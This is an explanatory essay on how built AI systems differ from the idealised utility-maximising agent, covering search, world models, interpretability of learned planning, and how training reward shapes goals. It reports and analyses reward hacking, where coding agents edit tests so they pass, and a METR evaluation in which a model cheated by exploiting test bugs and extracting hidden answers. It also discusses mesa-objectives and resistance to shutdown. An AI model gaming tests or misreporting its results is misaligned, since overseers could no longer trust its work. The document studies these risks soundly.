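Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers could not already do. When he asked Tallinn which functions worried him, Tallinn also named the prediction function. Neither mentioned the loop in step 2, although no computer could finish it for any task of real interest.

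Tallinn had overlooked the same difficulty in an earlier email. He warned that someone could turn a harmless predictor into a dangerous agent by connecting it to a trivial master program, such as one that repeatedly queried it for the best packets to send to the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. A packet is a small block of data, and an ordinary one can carry 1,500 bytes, which allows about 10³⁶¹² different contents. If the predictor can only forecast the effect of a packet it is given, the master program has to find the right packet, which is far from trivial. If the predictor can output the best packet, whoever built it has already solved the search problem.

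Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky's proposal was mostly about whether a system that only gives advice would be safe, but he also pointed out that Google Maps does not check every possible route. He said he would start with a standard method called A* to find a route, and switch to a faster version called weighted A* if that was too slow.

A* keeps a list of the places it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest score

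f = g + w × h

where g is the driving time so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. In ordinary A*, w is 1. As long as h is never too high, ordinary A* returns a quickest route. In weighted A*, w is greater than 1, which makes the search favour places that seem close to the destination. It then usually examines fewer places, but it may settle for a slower route.

Suppose a driver can go through a motorway junction or a village, and the estimates of the remaining time happen to be exactly right.

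| Place | Minutes so far (g) | Minutes remaining (h) | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway junction | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Village | 50 | 20 | 70 | 90 |

With w = 1, the search continues from the junction and finds the 60-minute route. With w = 2, it continues from the village and reaches the destination after 70 minutes. No time remains at the destination, so its score is 70. This is lower than the junction's score of 100, so the search stops without finding the quicker route.

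Weighted A* never returns a route that takes more than w times as long as the quickest one, so the limit here is 120 minutes. When the search stops, either it has found a quickest route or a place on one is still on the list. That place's score, g + w × h, is at most w × (g + h), which is at most w times the quickest route's total time. The search always takes the lowest score on the list, so the route it returned can't have a higher score than that place.

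The driver wants to arrive quickly in both cases, and only the value of w differs. This is a small example of the critic's point in the 2012 dispute, with a numerical limit on how much it can matter. But the guarantee relies on a complete map, travel times that add up along the route, and an estimate that is never too high. Nobody has such an estimate for a task like starting a profitable company.

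Yudkowsky also used the Rubik's cube to show that search can be hard even when predicting and evaluating outcomes is easy. Anyone can predict exactly what a turn of the cube will do and count the turns in a solution. Yet it took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to establish that 20 turns are enough for every position, and that result does not provide a simple way to find the shortest solution from a given position. For open-ended problems, he expected an AI to produce at best a good answer, which would depend on both its utility function and the sort of answer its algorithms could easily generate.

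So one of the best-known defenders of the idealised agent accepts the engineering fact and disagrees with the critics only about how much difference it makes.

### How built systems narrow the choice

In the same emails, Karnofsky observed that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, not from a program learning the game from its rules. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn chess from its rules. It combines a search with a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position before the search examines any of them. These probabilities are AlphaZero's proposal distribution, which is how likely a system is to come up with each candidate action before it evaluates any.

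AlphaZero runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position and a is a move. Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number of those that then took the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried.

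Suppose a position has only two moves. The network gives a solid move a probability of 0.999 and a surprising sacrifice 0.001. The solid move averages 0.1, an untried move counts as 0, and c is 1. The search would first try the sacrifice after about 12,000 simulations. AlphaZero ran 800 per move during training, so it would have missed the sacrifice even if the sacrifice forced a win. To reduce this risk, the designers added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search in training. They also trained the network to imitate the search, so that moves the search often chose became more probable the next time.

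Narrowing its search made AlphaZero stronger. It beat Stockfish, then one of the best conventional chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

A chess program can give every legal move a probability. A simulated human body with 21 motors has about 480 trillion possible actions even if each motor has only five settings, and in practice the settings vary continuously. DeepMind's Sampled MuZero, from 2021, draws a small number of candidate actions from the policy and searches only among those, so an action outside the sample cannot be chosen at that step, however good it is. Its calculations correct for more likely actions appearing more often in the sample.

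Language models use a simpler version of this idea called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n complete answers, a separate scoring model rates them, and the software keeps the one with the highest rating. The scoring model can pick only from what the language model wrote, which limits how much it can change. If the model produces a certain answer with probability p, best-of-n sampling returns that answer with a probability of at most n × p. (Picking the top score also favours answers that the scoring model overrates, a separate problem that grows with n.)

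Reasoning models can use earlier candidates to generate better ones. A model may write a plan, find a flaw in it, and write a better one, so each attempt changes the probabilities for the next. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a repair to a program depends on 20 yes-or-no decisions. Guessing all 20 at once has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but an agent that can test each decision before going on to the next needs at most 20 tests. Error messages often give a coding agent this kind of feedback, though few tasks divide so easily into steps that can be tested separately.

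AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works rather like Pollock's loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the better programs go back to the model to be changed further. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It did this without listing the possible programs. The tests gave it a reliable score at every round, and the language model proposed changes that were much better than random ones.

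### Rare actions, more samples and more training

The importance of the proposal distribution shows up in a short calculation. Suppose a system proposes a certain action with probability p each time it generates a candidate, and it generates n candidates independently. The chance that the action appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a probability p of one in a million of being a particular action, 100 candidates have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including it. The system would almost never take that action, even if it were worth ten times as much as any other. With a million candidates, the chance of including it is 63 per cent.

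| Probability per candidate (p) | Chance with 100 candidates | Chance with 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |

More computing power moves a system to the right in this table. Reinforcement learning moves it down, because rewarding an action raises p itself. Developers often train a language model with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The best possible policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

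new p(a) = old p(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for answer a, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Let one answer earn a reward of 1 and all others 0, and let β be 0.1. The factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so an answer that began at one in a million ends up at about 2.2 per cent. In 100 candidates it would then appear with a probability of about 89 per cent. The formula also contains both sides of the 2012 dispute, since the final probability depends on the reward and on how likely the answer was to begin with.

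Training may not reach this best policy, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces. If p is one in a million and the model writes ten million answers during training, the rare answer will appear about ten times, and training can reinforce it. If p is one in a trillion, the chance that it appears even once is about one in 100,000. Developers can overcome this by rewarding partial progress or by training first on easier problems, so that the model learns parts of the solution before it has to produce all of it.

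The effect on p can be large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised its R1-Zero model's single-attempt success rate from 15.6 to 71 per cent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition.

Researchers disagree about whether such training finds new solutions or mostly makes existing ones more likely. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each model had many attempts. This suggests that the solutions were already in the proposal distribution, and that training made some more likely and others rarer. ProRL, an Nvidia paper from the same year, reported that a model trained for longer on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that the original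 model failed however many attempts it had. Both results may be right, since longer training gives a model more chances to build one skill on another.

### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for long plans that give no feedback until the end. If the system has a one-in-ten chance of proposing the right step at each point, it has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a correct six-step plan. With a thousand times more computing power, it could find plans only three steps longer. No foreseeable increase in computing power would let it find a 50-step plan this way. Finding a strategy for reorganising an economy is probably a problem of this kind, because trials are slow and nobody can score the intermediate steps reliably. Anyone who predicts that an AI will find the best strategy for such a task needs to explain how it would come up with that strategy, and the formula for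 the idealised agent doesn't explain this.

Training weakens the objection much faster than extra samples do. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from one in ten to nine in ten, the six-step plan succeeds on the first attempt 53 per cent of the time. Even the 50-step plan succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so a system that can check its results can easily find a success by trying repeatedly. Mathematics and programming suit this approach well, since a program can often score the answers and the system can practise millions of times. Anyone who judged by the size of the action space alone would have badly underestimated what AI systems now do in these fields.

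The objection also gives little reassurance about harmful actions that are easy to think of. A coding model might propose a familiar trick, such as editing a test to make it pass, once in a thousand attempts. Over 10,000 training attempts, it would do so about ten times, and if the reward depended only on the tests, training would make the trick more common. A rare action can matter even when nothing makes it more common. If a model takes a harmful action once in a million requests and the service handles 100 million requests a day, the action will happen about 100 times a day.

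## Predicting outcomes: do built systems contain a model of the world

The idealised agent's second task is to predict what each action would lead to, which requires a world model. No real machine could run AIXI's world model, so developers have had to find other sources of prediction or build systems that don't predict outcomes.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system that are called world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a narrower definition that suits the idealised agent better: a world model lets an agent infer its present situation and predict how its own actions would change it. Predicting what usually comes next is not enough. Someone who has only watched a street can predict rain from open umbrellas, but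 would be wrong to expect that opening an umbrella causes rain.

### What different systems predict

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, contains an explicit simulator. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, but MuZero has to learn from experience how a game responds to its moves. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Another part takes this list and a possible action, and outputs a new list and a predicted reward. A third estimates from a list how well the game will go from there. Before every move, MuZero uses these parts to simulate many lines of play and chooses its move based on the results. This is close to what the idealised agent does, except that MuZero examines only some of the possible lines.

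DeepMind trained these lists only to predict rewards, results and good moves, not to match what appears on the screen. The simulator can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the score. This saves computation in a game, but if a household robot were trained the same way, its predictions might leave out a broken vase that nobody had thought to score.

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its simulator during training to improve its policy. It learns to predict rewards and a compressed version of what it will observe, then trains the policy on simulated sequences of about 15 steps. When Dreamer acts, the policy picks an action directly from the current situation, without running the simulator forward to compare alternatives.

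Many reinforcement-learning systems have no simulator and learn purely by trial and error. Some of them learn to estimate the total future reward of an action. This single number combines two steps that the idealised agent keeps separate, predicting an outcome and scoring it. Such a system may estimate that an action is worth 8 without representing anything that would happen after it. If its designers change the goal, the 8 no longer applies, whereas a prediction of the outcome could be scored again under the new goal.

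When a language model runs as an agent, the token it predicts may be part of a command, and the token's probability then describes how likely the model is to issue that command, not what the command would do. A language model can also forecast results, because commands in its training data are often followed by the computer's response, but the agent loop doesn't require a forecast before each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes a policy, which goes from a situation to an action, from a world model, which goes from a situation and an action to the next situation. According to the paper, research on language-model agents has dealt almost exclusively with policies. Its contribution is a language model trained to predict how software environments respond, used either as a separate simulator or as part of the agent.

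A simulator doesn't always improve decisions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a limit for systems that predict what would happen before choosing between candidates. Such a system computes its prediction from information it already has, so the prediction adds no new evidence. If that information makes the best-looking candidate 70 per cent likely to be right, simulation can't raise the system's accuracy above 70 per cent. However, the proof compares ways of deciding that use the same information, not networks of the same size. In chess, the position and the rules already determine the best moves, but simulation can help a machine with limited computing power work them out.

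### The world-model theorem

Perhaps a system that is good enough at many tasks must acquire a world model, even if nobody designs one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, written P. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of items in its longest sequence. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far, and returns one action.

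The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational, has consistent preferences or was built in any particular way.

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability P and then swings shut again. A researcher who doesn't know P gives the robot the goal of either pressing the red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or pressing the blue button and then having it open more than k times. The researcher repeats this for every k from 0 to 9 and records only which button the robot presses each time.

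If P is 0.7 and k is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times out of ten, so a competent robot presses blue. When k is 7, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot presses red. The switch to red at seven gives an estimate of 0.7, although the researcher never saw the robot touch the door. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete model of the world. The estimate is rougher if the robot is less competent. With a δ of 0.5, the robot could first press red when k is 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

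In general, if P̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error for an event with a true probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Long goals matter more than a high success rate. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have the probability right to within 0.07. But Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities if it only pursues goals it must reach in the next step.

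The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an event with a true probability of one in 1,000, the formula allows an error of about 0.005 when n is 101 and δ is 0.1. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is. This matters for safety because many of the outcomes people most want an AI to foresee are rare accidents.

How much an agent's behaviour reveals about the world depends largely on the variety of its goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward, and finds that its policy contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one precise number. A full model of the same world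 consists of 2,000 probabilities. A system trained for one purpose can therefore be perfect at it while its behaviour reveals very little about the world.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that someone could extract a model from the agent's behaviour, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could instead look up the right button for every bet in an enormous table. A researcher could recover P from the table, although looking up an entry involves no prediction. No real system could store such a table for a sizeable world, which is a reason to expect real systems to work out the answers in some more compact way. But this argument depends on limited memory, which the theorem doesn't assume.

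*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the whole state of the world. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could reach one half by tossing a coin over every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing. Strangely, the extension also implies that even an agent that couldn't tell any two states apart would have to contain a model of the world to succeed at these goals.

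Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which set no deadline. After pressing a button, the robot could wander about at random and would eventually push the door ten times, so only the first choice takes skill. The theorem's "general agent" is therefore very good at judging odds, but not necessarily at getting anything done. Cifuentes suggests that the result might become false if slow agents were penalised.

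Real agents complete tasks, but nobody has tested them on thousands of bets about doors. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) therefore assumes only that the agent does well on average over some set of prediction tasks, and works out what it must represent to do so. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 20. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate, so an agent that loses 6 per cent chooses wrongly 8 per cent of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, it can choose wrongly every time and lose less than 4 per cent. To perform well, an agent therefore needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test and that clearly affect the result. Nayebi also shows that an agent that sees only part of the world needs a memory that separates histories calling for different predictions.

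Assuming that an agent is competent at every goal up to some depth raises a further problem. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best possible at each stage does 63 per cent worse over 100 stages. Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's model one transition at a time, by testing the agent on goals that depend only on that single step from one state to another.

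In one of their experiments, agents with an incomplete map of a 625-state maze had to fetch a key and open a door. Both objects were at transitions that had passed the test, and the agents took nearly the best route. When they had to find a pen and write on paper, at transitions that had failed the test, they behaved erratically and often went round in circles. The agents planned their routes with A* on a map built from their own experience, so the experiment is evidence about the certification method and doesn't show whether a system without a map would acquire one.

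Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract a model of the world from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, even in an environment the supervisors don't understand. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this would be harder. Where an agent performs badly, Lu and colleagues can construct a false model of the world under which its behaviour would look competent, so its behaviour alone doesn't show what the world is like there. Their certification also needs a good independent estimate of the probability in question, which supervisors would often lack in an unfamiliar environment.

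All these results assume fixed probabilities, whereas markets, software and other people change in response to what an agent does. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to place even greater demands on an agent. They conclude that an agent able to handle a wide range of real tasks would be at least as hard to train as an accurate model of the world. This gives some support to both sides of the argument over the idealised agent, because a very generally competent agent would be able to predict outcomes, but the difficulty of prediction limits how general its competence can be.

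### Looking for plans inside a network

To find out whether a system uses its predictions, researchers have to look inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a simulator or a search procedure.

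Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these directions from the network's internal activity. The probes predicted the player's later moves far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

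A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers next changed the network's activity. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The change succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. Each figure below is the success rate over 200 levels, averaged over five sets of probes.

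| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In another test, the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate with each round. During training, the extra computation began to help the network solve more puzzles only once the probes could reliably decode its plans.

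This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it is mainly examples where a decoded route changes after meeting an obstacle. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of networks learn to plan in less tidy environments. Sokoban strongly rewards planning, and its grid made it easy to guess where in the network to look.

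Jenner and colleagues had earlier found something similar in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with search switched off. They replaced the network's activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right move. The reduction was unusually large for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line. Cutting a single connection that carried information between such squares also had a disproportionate effect, and a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. However, they had selected tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

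*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network considers more than one line of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solution appears partway through the network and then disappears, and concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead.

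Unlike the two networks above, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, is a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how it works. The researchers approximated part of the model with another network built from 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used this approximation to form hypotheses about how the model works, then tested them by changing the activity of the original.

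In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that improvised one word at a time would deal with the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

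The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some of its plans. They also estimate that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. In the poem, the model anticipates its own next rhyme, about seven words away, and no outside world responds to what it writes. The experiment is good evidence that a system trained to predict the next word can prepare for later ones, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast the effects of a command on somebody's computer.

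### Strong play and faulty maps

A system can also act well with little or no looking ahead. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights on 10 million chess games annotated by the chess program Stockfish. The network estimated the chance of winning for each legal move, and the software played the move with the highest estimate. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299.

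This player lists every legal move, scores each one and picks the one with the highest score, so it clearly has three of the idealised agent's four parts. The fourth, predicting outcomes, is missing. Stockfish had already looked ahead when training began, and the network learned to imitate its evaluations, though it may also have learned some look-ahead of its own, as Leela's network did. The missing part caused a weakness in easily won positions, where nearly every move has a winning chance of about 99 per cent and the estimates don't distinguish a move that makes progress from one that shuffles a piece back and forth. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions so that the games would end.

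A system can also predict well with a poor model of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks like those used in language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these directions implied, it contained impossible streets, some of them running over the top of others. Closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut the share of successful journeys from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. In 2025, Vafa and others trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces involved, its predictions implied different and nonsensical laws of gravity for different samples of data.

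These were small networks trained on narrow data, so their failures don't show that current language models, which have also been trained on maps and physics textbooks, would fail in the same way. The failures do fit Nayebi's result. Ordinary journeys never tested whether the networks had learned what lay along other roads, so the networks could do well without learning it.

### The range of present predictions

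MuZero's predictions come closest to the idealised agent's, but only within games and for outcomes that affect its score. Researchers have found shorter and patchier predictions in networks trained without a simulator: the rest of a small puzzle, up to seven moves of chess, or the end of a line of verse. These predictions mostly concern actions the network is already likely to take. Nobody has found a language model that internally works out a range of outcomes for each of its options.

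Language-model agents can extend this range by writing their forecasts down, for instance that deleting a folder will break the program that uses it. The forecast then becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next action, so it can influence what the agent does. It is harder to establish how much influence it has, because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one. But inside the network, one pathway had estimated the approximate sum while another had worked out the last digit.

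Some safety arguments require a system to predict very little. The coding agent from the start of the report only had to predict that the edited tests would pass, an outcome one step ahead and familiar from many examples in its training data. A plan to deceive its operators for months would require good predictions of how particular people would react to things they had never seen. The theorem gives some reason to expect that systems that succeed at longer and more varied tasks make better predictions, at least about whatever those tasks depend on.

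It gives no such reason for side effects that the tasks never test. The idealised agent knows the risks of everything it does, so any harm it causes happens because its utility function permits it. A built system can also cause harm because its model leaves out the thing it damages, and correcting its goals would not prevent that.

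## Scoring outcomes: training reward and the goals a system ends up with

The idealised agent uses its utility function every time it compares two plans. In reinforcement learning, developers also write a rule that assigns numerical rewards, but they use the rewards to adjust the network's weights. Once training stops, the network can run without anyone calculating a reward.

### One training update

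Policy-gradient methods are the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version, the training program changes the weights θ after each attempt by

Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, r is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor, ∇ log π(a), is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make that action more likely. The step therefore makes an action more likely if it earned more than the baseline and less likely if it earned less.

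Suppose the coding agent that can either repair a program or edit the tests has a network of just two weights, one per action, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's weight. It starts with a 10 per cent chance of editing the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and they pass after 95 per cent of edits and 70 per cent of repairs. The baseline is the average reward, 0.725, and α is 1.

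| What happens in this attempt | r − b | Chance of editing next time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent edits, tests pass | 0.275 | 15.4% |
| Agent edits, tests fail | −0.725 | 2.9% |
| Agent repairs, tests pass | 0.275 | 9.5% |
| Agent repairs, tests fail | −0.725 | 11.4% |

If we weight each row by how often it occurs, one update raises the agent's chance of editing the tests from 10 to about 10.5 per cent on average. After enough updates, the agent edits them nearly every time.

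Only two weights remain after training. They don't contain the reward, the tests or any statement that passing is good. If the engineers gave editing a score of zero, an idealised agent that used their scores as its utility function would go back to repairing at once, but the trained agent would keep editing until more training changed its weights.

Adding a constant also affects utilities and rewards differently. Adding five to every utility never changes the idealised agent's choice. But if the engineers added five to every reward and left out the baseline, a repair that failed the tests would receive a reward of 5, and the update would raise the chance of repairing from 90 to 96 per cent. The effects of the added five cancel out on average, but they make training erratic, so programmers subtract a baseline to reduce them.

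Some systems do use a score when they run. MuZero estimates how well each line of play will go, best-of-n sampling uses a scoring model, and a coding agent can run any tests it has access to. Learning is also separate from acting only if training ends. The LessWrong essay *two notions of a goal* explains that, after release, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning while they act.

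A reward is unreliable even as a record of what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, engineers reward passing tests because they want working programs and believe that working programs usually pass.

### Why a trained agent might not want reward

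In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued from this mechanism that agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally not come to value reward above other things, and that researchers should stop thinking of reward as a utility function. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

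Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens whatever processing led the robot to bin the rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. A robot whose goal is to clear rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

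A common argument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies the reward, such as clearing rubbish. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it.

There are also proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these proofs assume the agent tries everything, which real agents don't do. For example, someone who never takes a drug won't become addicted to it, however rewarding it might be.

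He limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a world model, and accepted that AIXI would seize its reward channel. He also said he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap turned out to be important because a language model has already been trained on text about graders and test suites before its reinforcement learning begins. If it writes that the grader probably checks only three cases, and then scores well by handling those three, the update reinforces that reasoning along with the rest of the answer.

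### Goals that training did not specify

A trained network could still pursue a goal when it runs, even if that goal isn't the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what someone has optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself such a search, and if it produces a network that also searches in this way, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

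In one example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red. An agent that searches for red things gets the same reward in training as one that searches for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that searches for red things may plan an excellent route to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce a network that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates still in play. Training has P bits to spend and faces N kinds of task, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs, and divide the rest among ready-made rules for the N tasks. Each task then gets

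(P − f(x)) / N + x

Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x, both invented for illustration.

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task with ready-made rules only (x = 0) | Bits per task with search only (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, ready-made rules do better with five kinds of task, but with 50, training does better to produce a network that searches. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they also expect limits on running time to favour ready-made rules. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined fits the model fairly well, since it faced many different puzzles and learned to plan, but a plan for pushing four boxes is much narrower than a general objective. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and say that this assumption needs more work.

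On either account, we can't conclude that a system maximises a certain reward just because developers trained it on that reward. Turner's view is that the reward doesn't belong in the place of U in the expected-utility formula, and that we can better predict the system by asking which behaviour training has strengthened, and in which situations. Hubinger and colleagues allow that the formula might fit quite well, with a utility function that nobody wrote down. The arguments about gathering resources and resisting shutdown could then still apply, since they are supposed to hold for almost any utility function, and perfecting the reward would not be enough to rule out those behaviours.

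### Models that cheat for a better score

Recent models nevertheless do things that raise their score but undermine the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how to count runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

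| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement, and notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

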